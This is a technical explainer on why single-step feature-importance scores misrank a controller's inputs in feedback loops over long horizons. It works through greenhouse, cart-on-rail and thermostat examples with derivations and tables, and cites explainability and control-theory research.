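# Why simple feature-importance scores misjudge which inputs matter for closed-loop control over long horizons

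## What an importance score measures, and what a feedback loop changes

A feature-importance score measures how much an input affects a model's output relative to the other inputs. Engineers use these scores to explain a trained model, look for faults in it and decide which sensors are worth buying. Most of the common scores come from work on prediction, where a model's output does not affect its later inputs. A controller's actions change the inputs it receives next, so an input's importance can depend on effects that appear many steps later.

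Take a controller that waters a greenhouse once a day. The *state* is everything about the greenhouse that bears on what happens next: the water at each depth of soil, the size of the plants, the health of their roots. The controller receives only part of this, its *observation*, which here means readings from a moisture probe and a thermometer. A *policy* is the rule or network that turns an observation into an *action*, in this case a number of litres. Each day brings a *reward*, say the plants' growth minus the cost of the water, and the sum of rewards over a run is the *return*. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write it in the standard form

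$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which one counts consequences. For the greenhouse it could be a day or a ninety-day season.

A policy runs in a *closed loop* when its actions change its later observations. A greenhouse controller that waters too much today measures wetter soil tomorrow, whereas an image classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat has no effect on the next photograph. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) draw the same contrast in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, their study of saliency maps, which are pictures showing the parts of a game screen that most change an agent's output. They note that an agent's actions can interact over long periods, while a classifier only maps images to labels. An *open-loop test* replays recorded observations to the policy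 and compares its outputs with some reference, so the policy's actions don't affect what it observes next.

### The common scores

Write f for the output under study (for a controller, the action a) and x₁ to x_d for the inputs. The simplest score needs no access to the policy at all, only a log. It is the correlation of an input with the action, where σ stands for a standard deviation:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, a)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_a}$$

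The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes with input xᵢ at one point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these formulas, notes that where f is locally flat, an input can have a gradient near zero and still be able to change the output a great deal. For example, when a valve is already fully open, slightly drier soil cannot open it further, so the moisture probe's gradient is zero on the days when the plants need water most.

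Gradients also depend on units. Suppose the watering rule adds 0.5 litres per degree of warmth and subtracts 0.1 litres per percentage point of soil moisture. The gradient puts temperature first, five to one. But if the greenhouse temperature varies by only half a degree from day to day while moisture varies by ten points, the typical effect of temperature is 0.25 litres and that of moisture is a full litre. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) gives the usual correction, which scales the gradient by the spread of the input and of the output:

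$$S_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear policy with uncorrelated inputs this is the same number as the correlation above.

Masking replaces one input by a stand-in value x′ᵢ and records how far the output moves:

$$m_i = \left| f(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_d) - f(x_1,\dots,x_i',\dots,x_d)\right|$$

A popular variant, permutation importance, shuffles one input across the whole dataset and measures the rise in the model's error.

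The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. It is an input's average added contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be revealed. With N the set of all d inputs, and v(S) the output when the model knows only the inputs in the set S,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

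With two inputs there are only two orders, so φ₁ is half of v({1}) − v(∅) plus half of v({1,2}) − v({2}). Suppose a rule releases one litre only if the soil is dry (x₁ = 1) and the sun is down (x₂ = 1), so that f = x₁x₂, and an unknown input is set to 0. On a dry night, revealing dryness before darkness adds nothing, and revealing it after darkness adds the whole litre. Dryness therefore gets ½, and so does darkness. Masking gives each of them 1, for a total of two litres when only one was released. If instead the rule releases the litre when either of two probes reads "dry", and both do, masking gives each probe 0 because the other still triggers the release. The Shapley values are again ½ and ½.

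Importance scores can disagree even without a feedback loop. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

Any of these is a *one-step score* when f is the action or the immediate reward at a single moment. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods all simulate the removal of inputs and differ in three independent choices: how to remove inputs, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. For a controller, the choice of behaviour matters most. The Shapley formula allows v to be the return of a whole run, but using the next action takes much less computation.

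### Two routes from an input to the return

Suppose someone nudges one reading on day t and leaves the greenhouse itself alone. Since G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}, the chain rule gives, for a smooth system without randomness,

$$\frac{\partial G_t}{\partial x_{t,i}} = \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial x_{t,i}}\left[\frac{\partial R_{t+1}}{\partial a_t} + \gamma\,\frac{\partial G_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}\right]$$

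The factor outside the bracket is the ordinary gradient score, which is the gradient of the action and omits everything inside the bracket. Inside the bracket, ∂R/∂a is the action's immediate effect, since an extra litre costs money today. The other term covers the action's later effects, such as wetter soil, a different reading and dose tomorrow, and so on to the horizon.

This omission is harmless when scores are compared at a single moment and the action is a single number, because the bracket is then the same for every input and cannot change their order. But the bracket varies from day to day, and people usually average scores over many days, so leaving it out can change the order. For example, a switch that shuts the valve when water stands around the roots might change the action on two days in ninety, by two litres each time, an average of about 0.04 litres a day. A thermometer that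 shifts every dose by 0.1 litres would score more than twice as high. Yet the moisture probe lets the policy correct a surplus of 0.1 litres the next morning, while if the roots drown on day 20, the plants grow less on all seventy remaining days.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, study an irrigation policy trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error on rewards. The policy sets each day's water from humidity, crop weight and radiation. A saliency score measures how much today's irrigation changes when the humidity reading changes and the other inputs stay fixed. But humidity also affects crop weight, which the policy reads too, and today's humidity can influence tomorrow's irrigation. Wang and colleagues therefore use an *intervention*, in which they set humidity from outside, follow its consequences through a causal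 model, and then measure the change in the action. Humidity comes out more important than it does on the saliency score. The method needs a causal diagram that someone already trusts, and by default it still measures effects on actions, which may not carry over to the harvest.

The measure that takes in both routes is the *whole-run effect*, the change in return or task success when one replaces an input and runs the loop again to the end:

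$$W_i = J(\pi) - J(\pi_{-i})$$

Here J is the average return over many runs, and π₋ᵢ is the same policy with a stand-in for input i at every step. Measuring this effect requires a simulator, or a real greenhouse and a spare season. Some studies use "effect on return" for a different quantity. Beechey and colleagues, for instance, hide an input only in the state they are explaining. This isolates the contribution of that state, but does not measure the effect of losing a sensor for the whole run.

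### What this policy uses, and what the task needs

People read a ranking of inputs as showing either which inputs this policy uses or which inputs the task needs. The second reading concerns every policy that could have been built, not just this one. We can define the task's need for input i as the best return achievable with all inputs minus the best return achievable without i. W differs because it keeps the policy fixed. A policy may rely heavily on one of two identical probes, which makes W large for that probe even though a policy trained on the other would do just as well. A policy may also have failed to learn to use a valuable sensor, in which case W is zero for that sensor.

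A related split exists in prediction. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The version of the Shapley value that follows the model gives body mass index no credit because the model never receives it, while the version that follows the data gives it some because it correlates with inputs the model receives. They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. For people refused a loan, changes chosen using the version that follows the model lowered their predicted risk of default far more than changes chosen using the other. In a simulated search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determine a drug response, the version that follows the data found more of the right genes.

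The question about the world is harder to answer for a controller than it was for the genes, because the policy helped to produce the data. The log records which inputs carried information while that particular policy was running.

A second example from Wang and colleagues shows how a score can describe a policy correctly but misjudge which inputs the task needs. A car must cover a fixed distance as fast as possible and stop at the end. It has three inputs: its speed, its distance from the start and its distance to the end. The optimal rule accelerates at full power until the remaining distance equals the stopping distance from top speed, then brakes at full power. The rule uses only the remaining distance, so a saliency score for the distance from the start is always zero. Wang and colleagues' own score gives the two distances the same peak importance, 0.502, because changing one always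 changes the other. Speed gets zero throughout, which is correct for this rule. But stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car slowed by a headwind would brake at the usual point and stop short. A better rule would need speed as an input, so it would be a mistake to remove the speedometer because of its zero score.

The inputs that help forecast the return can differ from those that influence behaviour or outcomes, so Beechey and colleagues treat predictions separately from both. In an example from Wang and colleagues, crop pests lower the expected harvest and so rank high on a score computed from predicted value, though they don't affect how much water the policy should give. An input's importance to a forecast also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. In Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, *Explaining an Agent's Future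 Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) found the bricks relatively more important for the reward expected 40 steps ahead than for the next step. The ball mostly showed the opposite pattern, with one unexplained exception.

### What to put in place of a removed input

All of this assumes that an input can be removed, which is usually impossible because a trained network requires a number in every slot. As *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, the replacement value must be a legal input, so the network cannot distinguish a missing reading from a real one with the same value. The usual choice is zero, which on a moisture probe means completely dry soil. Other choices are the input's mean, random noise, a sample from the data or, for images, a blur. Training a new policy without the input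 avoids the problem but, as Beechey and colleagues note, the new policy solves a different problem and may reveal little about how the old one would behave. Retraining is much more informative about what the task needs than about what the existing policy uses.

The choice of stand-ins can change which input gets the credit. In the dry-night example, if the stand-ins are "dry" and "daytime" instead of two zeros, dryness gets no credit and darkness gets all of it, although the policy and the night are the same. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran a common test of attribution methods on image classifiers, which replaces the supposedly important pixels and measures how far the output falls. The winning method changed with the replacement. They proved that this happens even for a linear model, where gradient times input does best with zeros and the plain gradient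 does best with added uniform noise. None of the standard replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image realistic.

Unrealistic replacements distort scores because they test the model on situations absent from its training data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, showed that shuffling one of two correlated inputs makes random forests and neural networks extrapolate far from their training data and overstates the importance of both inputs. The model's behavior in such situations may be accidental. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that even the random initial weights then influence the scores.

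The error can be large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house prices. Under free shuffling, the share of land zoned for large lots was the most important input, with a score of about 220. When they kept the shuffled values consistent with the other inputs, the score fell to 0.72. For one house, valued at 8.8 on a scale with a mean of 22.5, the property-tax rate had a Shapley value of 448, because the calculation included imaginary houses with predicted prices as low as −1000. The errors were much smaller for a random forest fitted to the same data, so their size depends on how extreme a model's predictions become when it extrapolates.

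Using only realistic replacements can give credit to an input the policy ignores. Suppose a policy copies its first input, f = x₁, and ignores a second input, x₂, that always equals x₁. Both inputs equal 1 today and average 0. If the replacement for x₁ is drawn independently from the data, the Shapley values are 1 and 0. These values describe the policy correctly, but the calculation uses pairs of readings that never occur. Requiring the replacement to agree with the known input avoids impossible pairs, but the Shapley values become ½ and ½ because knowing x₂ reveals x₁.

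In a closed loop, the stand-in for an input acts at every step, so its faults accumulate. If a greenhouse policy receives a moisture reading of zero for ninety days, it will water at full rate until the plants drown. The collapse in return measures the harm of a false drought, which may be far larger than the value of knowing the moisture. The seasonal mean does less damage because it leads the policy to give roughly the dose that a sensible gardener without a probe would give. Fresh random draws from the log are plausible individually but form an unrealistic sequence, since soil does not go from soaked to parched and back in two nights. A complete trace from another season avoids this problem and carries no information about the water just poured, which is close to what losing the probe should mean. It can still conflict with the temperature readings if the borrowed season was cool and wet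 and this one is a heatwave.

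## A worked example: two sensors whose ranking reverses with the horizon

A cart rolls without friction along a straight rail, and a controller tries to hold it at a mark while gusts of wind push it about. Two exact sensors give its position p, in metres from the mark, and its velocity v, in metres per second. Once a second the controller changes the velocity by u and the wind changes it by w:

$$p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t), \qquad v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t) + w(t)$$

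The gusts are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The policy is u = −0.1p − 0.2v. Its position term pulls the cart back like a spring, and its velocity term acts as a brake. The system is small enough that we can calculate by hand both the usual importance scores and the effect of losing either sensor.

### The scores in ordinary running

With the policy in place, v(t+1) = −0.1p(t) + 0.8v(t) + w(t). After a long run the variances σ_p² and σ_v² and the covariance c stop changing, so each must equal its own value one step later:

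$$\sigma_p^2 = \sigma_p^2 + 2c + \sigma_v^2$$
$$c = -0.1\,\sigma_p^2 + 0.7\,c + 0.8\,\sigma_v^2$$
$$\sigma_v^2 = 0.01\,\sigma_p^2 - 0.16\,c + 0.64\,\sigma_v^2 + 1$$

The top line gives c = −σ_v²/2. Putting that into the middle line gives σ_p² = 9.5σ_v², and the bottom line then gives σ_v² = 1/0.185 ≈ 5.41. So σ_p² ≈ 51.35 and c ≈ −2.70. The steady spreads are about 7.17 metres in position and 2.32 metres per second in velocity.

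The action has variance 0.01σ_p² + 0.04σ_v² + 0.04c ≈ 0.622, a spread of 0.788. Its correlations with the two readings are

$$r_p = \frac{-0.1\,\sigma_p^2 - 0.2\,c}{\sigma_p\,\sigma_u} \approx \frac{-4.59}{5.65} \approx -0.81, \qquad r_v = \frac{-0.1\,c - 0.2\,\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v\,\sigma_u} \approx \frac{-0.81}{1.83} \approx -0.44$$

(Under tight control, correlation has the further fault that it can fall close to zero for a real cause.)

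Multiplying each gradient by the spread of its reading gives 0.1 × 7.17 ≈ 0.72 for position and 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.46 for velocity. Dividing by the spread of the action turns these into 0.91 and 0.59, which differ from the correlations only because p and v are slightly correlated. Replacing a reading with zero produces a root-mean-square change in the action of 0.72 for position and 0.46 for velocity. Because the policy is linear, Shapley values with a baseline of zero are the same. All these scores rank position first.

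The raw gradient instead ranks velocity first, at 0.2 against 0.1 for position. But if the speedometer reads in kilometres per hour, the velocity gradient becomes 0.2/3.6 ≈ 0.056 and position ranks first again. An engineer who trusted these scores and could keep only one sensor would choose the position sensor.

### Running the cart without one sensor

Now set one reading to zero, its long-run mean, at every step, and start the cart at rest on the mark. Each step multiplies the pair (p, v) by a matrix and adds the gust. Without velocity and without position, the matrices are

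$$M_{\text{no } v} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{no } p} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of such a matrix give the factors by which its natural patterns of motion grow or shrink at each step. With both sensors they are 0.9 ± 0.3i, with magnitude 0.949, so every disturbance dies away. Without velocity they are the roots of λ² − 2λ + 1.1 = 0, which are 1 ± 0.316i, with magnitude √1.1 ≈ 1.049, so disturbances grow by about 5 per cent a second. The spring has no damping, and it acts late because a push based on the present position moves the cart only in the following second. Each full swing takes about 20 seconds and is 2.7 times as wide as the one before.

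Without the position sensor, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.8. The brake still works, and the velocity varies less than with both sensors. But nothing pulls the cart back to the mark, so its position drifts as a random walk.

Let g_k be the displacement caused by a unit gust that entered the velocity k steps ago. The gusts are independent, so the variance of p(t) is the sum of g_k² from k = 0 to t − 1, and the spread is its square root. Without velocity, g₀ = 0, g₁ = 1 and g_{k+1} = 2g_k − 1.1g_{k−1}. The first ten terms are 0, 1, 2, 2.9, 3.6, 4.01, 4.06, 3.71, 2.95 and 1.82. Their squares add up to 84.7, so the spread after ten steps is 9.2 metres. Without position, g_k = 5(1 − 0.8^k), the squares add up to 95.5 and the spread is 9.8 metres. The table continues the calculation and includes a column for a controller that is switched off (u = 0).

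| Steps from rest | Both sensors | No velocity | No position | Controller off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 17.6 | 18.0 | 49.7 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 81.0 | 32.7 | 201 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 892 | 48.2 | 573 |

For the first 24 steps, losing the position sensor and losing the velocity sensor hurt control about equally. Losing velocity is slightly worse from step 3 to step 9, and losing position is slightly worse from step 10 to step 24. From step 25 onwards, losing velocity is always worse, and by step 100 it is worse by a factor of more than 18. By then, the cart without its velocity reading does worse than it would with no controller at all.

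The choice of stand-in has little effect on this instability. A velocity trace borrowed from another run would disturb the cart in its own way but leave the eigenvalues at 1.049. Changing the spring's strength doesn't help either. Under the rule u = −kp, the two eigenvalues multiply to 1 + k, so any positive k makes the loop unstable, and with k at zero or below, nothing pulls the cart back.

A controller with memory, however, could estimate the velocity without the sensor by subtracting the previous position from the current one and adding its own last push. The estimate would miss only the effect of the latest gust. So this policy depends on the velocity sensor much more than the task requires.

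### A small change in a reading

In general, the bracket in the greenhouse's chain rule is the slope of the *action value* Q_π(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on. For a small change in one reading at one moment,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\partial Q_\pi}{\partial a}$$

Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved the corresponding result for a policy's parameters: the gradient of the return is this kind of product, averaged over the states that the policy visits. Their theorem covers sensors too if the parameter is the share of a reading that reaches the policy. Fading reading i by a small share ε changes the return at the rate

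$$\left.\frac{dJ}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, x_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial Q_\pi}{\partial a}\right]$$

Work on attacks uses the same quantities. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) holds a policy fixed and searches for the false observation that leads it to the action with the highest estimated long-run reward or safety cost.

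One-step scores leave out the slope of Q. The average over a run depends on whether the part of the action that comes from a reading tends to be large when the slope is large, and on whether the two have consistent signs.

The cart's cost is its squared distance from the mark. To test a reading, we shrink it by a fraction ε for one second, restore it, and add up the cost over the next H seconds. With H = 1, neither reading affects the cost, because a push changes the velocity first and the position a second later. With H = 2, the expected position is 0.9p + 1.8v, so an extra push changes its square at the rate 1.8p + 3.6v. Shrinking the position reading changes the push by 0.1εp, which raises the average cost by 0.1ε(1.8σ_p² + 3.6c) ≈ 8.3ε. For velocity, the rise is 0.2ε(1.8c + 3.6σ_v²) ≈ 2.9ε, so position ranks first, as it does in the one-step scores.

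| Horizon H, in seconds | Rise in cost per unit of ε, position | Rise in cost per unit of ε, velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 19.3 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 27.7 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 30.2 | 36.2 |
| 10 | −1.2 | 65.9 |
| No limit | −1.3 | 102.6 |

The ranking reverses at five seconds. The bottom row requires the long-run cost of starting from a given p and v. This equals the present cost plus the expected long-run cost one step later, minus the average cost per step. Solving for it gives 6.38p² + 15.14pv + 51.35v², up to a constant. The slope with respect to a push is then 4.9p + 97.3v, so the long-run harm from a wrong push depends almost entirely on the cart's velocity. Fading the velocity reading weakens the braking, and the resulting error always pushes the cart the way it is already going. The error from fading the position reading helps about as often as it hurts.

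Permanent fading gives the same result. Losing 1 per cent of the velocity reading raises the steady variance of p from 51.35 to 52.40, and losing half of it brings the loop to the edge of instability. Losing 1 per cent of the position reading lowers the variance by less than 0.02 per cent, because the spring is slightly too stiff for this brake.

*RL-IF* (2026) found a similar pattern in scores that rank a policy's training examples rather than its inputs. At a horizon of one step, TracIn, a gradient-based score, closely matched the effect of deleting an example and retraining, but it failed to capture the effects at longer horizons.

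### Removing a reading altogether

A small fade makes the position sensor look worthless, yet without it the cart wanders off. The two-factor formula is a slope at the present policy, and removing a sensor is a large change. An exact formula for large changes uses the *advantage* of an action, which compares it with what the policy would normally do:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Here V_π(s) is the expected return from state s when π chooses every action. For any two policies, Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what people now call the performance difference identity. In the form used by Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, it is

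$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\bigl[A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\bigr]$$

If π′ is the policy with one reading replaced, the left-hand side is the whole-run effect with its sign reversed. To compute the right-hand side, one runs the altered policy and scores each of its actions by that action's value under the original policy.

*Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) gives this short proof. The advantage of a_t is the expected value of r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t). In the discounted sum, the γV_π(s_{t+1}) from each step cancels the −V_π(s_{t+1}) from the next, leaving only −V_π(s₀) and the discounted rewards. In expectation, −V_π(s₀) equals −J(π) and the discounted rewards sum to J(π′).

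The cancellation works only if each step starts in the state where the previous one ended, so the states must come from a run of π′. If they come from a log of π, each action is compared correctly, but in a state that π′ may rarely visit, and the states into which π′ drives the system are missing. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". Schulman and colleagues use the old policy's states as an approximation, which they show has the correct value and gradient at the old policy. Further away, their error bound grows with the square of the change in the policy and contains the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is 39,600 at γ = 0.99.

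The cart shows how large the error can be. With no discounting, the long-run cost of adding a push δ to the policy's own action is

$$\delta\,(4.9\,p + 97.3\,v) + 51.4\,\delta^2$$

which is the advantage with its sign reversed. Losing the velocity reading means δ = 0.2v, and the cost comes to 0.97pv + 21.5v². Losing the position reading means δ = 0.1p, at a cost of p² + 9.7pv. Averaged over the states in a log of the intact cart, these are 114 and 25 per step. That puts velocity first, so accounting for the long-run cost of each push has already corrected the ranking. But in the states that the altered carts have reached by step 100, the same two expressions average about 1.26 million and 2,400. The log understates the gap because it has no record of a cart swinging hundreds of metres from the mark.

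### Stability

Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) derived the exact change in a linear loop's cost when its gains change, in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. Like the expression for the cart, theirs has one part proportional to the change in the gains and one proportional to its square, both weighted by the states of the altered policy. They also point out that the total cost becomes infinite once an eigenvalue moves outside the unit circle, making the loop unstable. A score based on how much an input changes the action can therefore seriously misrank an input that changes the action only slightly but keeps the eigenvalues inside the circle.

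Results on imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert from recorded examples, help here, because a policy with a missing input is an imperfect copy of the intact one. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that if the copy's own loop is stable, its extra cost over a run is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)$$

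times the sum of its action errors on the expert's states. A disturbance in that loop shrinks at least as fast as Cρ^t, and L limits how sharply the copy's action can change with the state. The one-step error then controls the long-run damage, up to a constant. The constant can be large when ρ is close to 1, and a cap on the damage doesn't guarantee the order of two inputs. For the cart without velocity there is no such constant, since no ρ below 1 exists.

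Errors can grow even when the original loop is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems that are stable both when left alone and under the expert, yet the errors of any smooth, deterministic copy of the expert can grow at least as fast as 1.05^H, up to a ceiling. In a simulation of one such system, the copy's error on held-out expert data fell during training while its closed-loop cost rose. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better later. Similarly, the cart ends up closer to the mark with its controller off than with the controller running without the velocity reading.

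### Where the one-step ranking would have been right

Over two to four seconds, position was the more important reading for small fades, so someone who re-plans from a fresh start every few seconds could reasonably use the one-step scores.

Damping can have the same effect. Suppose the cart runs through something thick and is tied loosely to the mark, so that it keeps half its displacement and a fifth of its velocity each second:

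$$p(t+1) = 0.5\,p(t) + v(t), \qquad v(t+1) = 0.2\,v(t) + u(t) + w(t)$$

Under the same policy, the spread-scaled gradients are 0.11 for position and 0.20 for velocity. The steady variance of p is 1.27 with both readings, 1.33 without position and 1.58 without velocity. Velocity ranks first by both the one-step scores and the whole-run effects. Mistakes fade within a few seconds here, and removing either reading leaves the loop stable.

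One-step scores also rank inputs correctly when an action error of a given size has the same long-run effect on performance whichever input caused it. This is nearly true when a linear policy is already optimal. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019), which restates the formula from Fazel and colleagues, notes that the part proportional to the change in the gains vanishes where the policy's gradient is zero. With a single action, the remaining part is a constant times the squared change in the action, which is the masking score squared. The formula still averages over the states the altered policy visits, so even for an optimal controller the masking score is reliable only if losing the input leaves the loop in roughly the same states.

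## Thermostats and a cooling plant: how good control hides causes from correlation

The cart's controller let its position vary by about 7 metres, which was plenty for a correlation to be measurable. Tighter control leaves much less variation. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in January and in May, so the room's recorded temperature shows almost no correlation with the weather or the heating, although it depends on both.

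Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a very simple controller of this kind. It can stand for an idealised thermostat, where P is the sensed temperature, R the dial setting, O the warmth that the heating adds and D the warmth that everything else adds or removes:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R-P), \qquad P = O + D$$

The heating changes at a rate proportional to the error R − P, so its level is a running total of past errors. This is called an integrating controller. Kennaway set the gain k to 100, held R at 0, and let D vary smoothly and randomly with a standard deviation of 1. D takes about a second to change substantially, while the controller corrects a sudden disturbance in about a hundredth of a second. The simulation ran for 1,000 seconds.

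| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating O and temperature P | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance D and temperature P | Yes, D affects P | 0.043 |
| Heating O and disturbance D | None, only by way of P | −0.999 |

The correlations are close to zero where a direct link exists and almost perfect where there is none.

With R = 0, the controller equation makes P proportional to the rate of change of O, and a bounded quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change. The reason is that x multiplied by dx/dt is the rate of change of x²/2. The average of that product over a run of length T is therefore

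$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T x\,\frac{dx}{dt}\,dt = \frac{x(T)^2 - x(0)^2}{2T}$$

which shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, provided x stays within bounds. Put less formally, a quantity that stays within bounds must rise through any given level about as often as it falls through it, so knowing the level doesn't help to predict the direction. An exponentially growing quantity is perfectly correlated with its rate of change, but it has no bounds.

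The other two correlations follow from this zero correlation. Since D = P − O, the covariance of P with D is just the variance of P, and their correlation is σ_P/σ_D. In the simulation, the standard deviation of the disturbance was 23.2 times that of the temperature, so this correlation is 1/23.2, or 0.043. Similarly, the correlation of O with D is −σ_O/σ_D = −√(1 − 1/23.2²), or −0.999. It is close to −1 because the heating has to cancel almost all of the disturbance to keep the temperature steady.

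Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as insignificant in a run of this length, because unrelated signals of this kind produce correlations with a standard deviation of 0.023. With a longer log, the correlation of 0.043 would be distinguishable from zero, but the correlation between heating and temperature would not, because its long-run value is zero.

A more general measure of dependence doesn't always help either. Kennaway's example is a capacitor, whose current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage is a sine wave, a plot of current against voltage traces an ellipse, so the dependence is easy to see. But if the voltage varies randomly and is sampled more slowly than it changes, the plot becomes a shapeless cloud, and every measure of dependence between the two tends to zero.

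In a second simulation, the dial setting R also varies, independently of D. The temperature follows the dial closely, with a correlation of 0.998. The heating must then supply roughly R − D, so it correlates at about 0.72 with the dial and −0.72 with the disturbance (the limit for perfect control is 1/√2, or 0.71), and at 0.72 with the temperature. The heating's correlation with the error R − P, the only quantity that drives it, is −0.002.

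### The faithfulness assumption

Many methods for inferring causes from recorded data represent the variables as a graph, with an arrow for each direct cause. They then assume *faithfulness*, which means that two variables are uncorrelated, either outright or with other variables held fixed, only when the shape of the graph requires it. Under this assumption, a cause is correlated with its effects.

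The usual defence of this assumption is that violations require a coincidence. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, gives the example of someone who exercises to burn calories, becomes hungry and eats as many calories as they burned. Exercise then has no net effect on calories, but only because the burning and the extra eating cancel exactly. Among all the possible strengths of these two effects, exact cancellation has probability zero.

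The thermostat needs no such coincidence. The correlation between its heating and the temperature is zero for every positive gain. The correlation between temperature and disturbance does depend on the gain, and better control reduces it. For a disturbance that swings back and forth at angular frequency ω, solving the two equations gives

$$\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_D} = \frac{\omega}{\sqrt{\omega^2 + k^2}}$$

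so once the controller is much faster than the disturbance, a tenfold increase in gain cuts the correlation about tenfold. A perfect controller would hold the temperature constant, and a constant correlates with nothing.

### Ranking a controller's inputs from its log

Suppose an engineer has a log of this thermostat and wants to know which measurements matter for its control. The candidates are the room sensor P and a perfect measurement of the disturbance D. The absolute correlation with the heating is 0.999 for D and 0.002 for P, so correlation ranks D first even though the thermostat reads only P.

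Running the loop gives the opposite ranking. If we replace the room reading with its mean of zero, the heating stops changing and the temperature follows the weather, so the temperature's spread rises from 0.043 to 1. Removing the measurement of D changes nothing, because the thermostat never received it. Similarly, an input in driving logs can predict an expert's actions without being useful for driving.

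The right amount of heating is almost exactly −D, but the disturbance would be the better input for a new controller only if it could be measured completely. In Kennaway's third simulation, the observable part of the disturbance accounts for 90 per cent of its variance. The thermostat, which measures none of the disturbance, keeps the spread of the temperature to 0.046. A controller that cancelled the observable part perfectly but had no room sensor would leave the rest uncorrected, with a spread of 0.318, about seven times as large.

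The standard remedy, putting all the recorded variables into one regression, also fails because of the unobserved 10 per cent. The spreads and correlations that Kennaway reports imply that a regression of temperature on heating and observed disturbance would estimate the warming from one unit of heating at about 0.02 units, when the true figure is 1.

Gradient and masking scores don't share this fault, because they are computed from the policy, not its log. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the output is k(R − P) and the dial varies. The output's correlations are −0.041 with the temperature and 0.034 with the dial, although these two inputs determine it completely. The gradients are correct: −k for the temperature and k for the dial. Gradient and masking scores still leave out the later effects of the action, as the cart showed. They also need a policy, so an engineer with only a log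 must first fit a model to it.

### Timing, time scales and intervention

A finer log recovers some of the missing structure, including the controller's rule, but only for someone who compares the temperature with the change in heating instead of its level. If the thermostat's log has entries well under a hundredth of a second apart, the change in heating from one entry to the next is almost exactly −k times the temperature multiplied by the interval, and its correlation with the temperature is close to −1. The level of heating remained uncorrelated with the temperature even when Kennaway made the disturbances ten times faster than the controller's response, because the heating was still a running total of the temperature.

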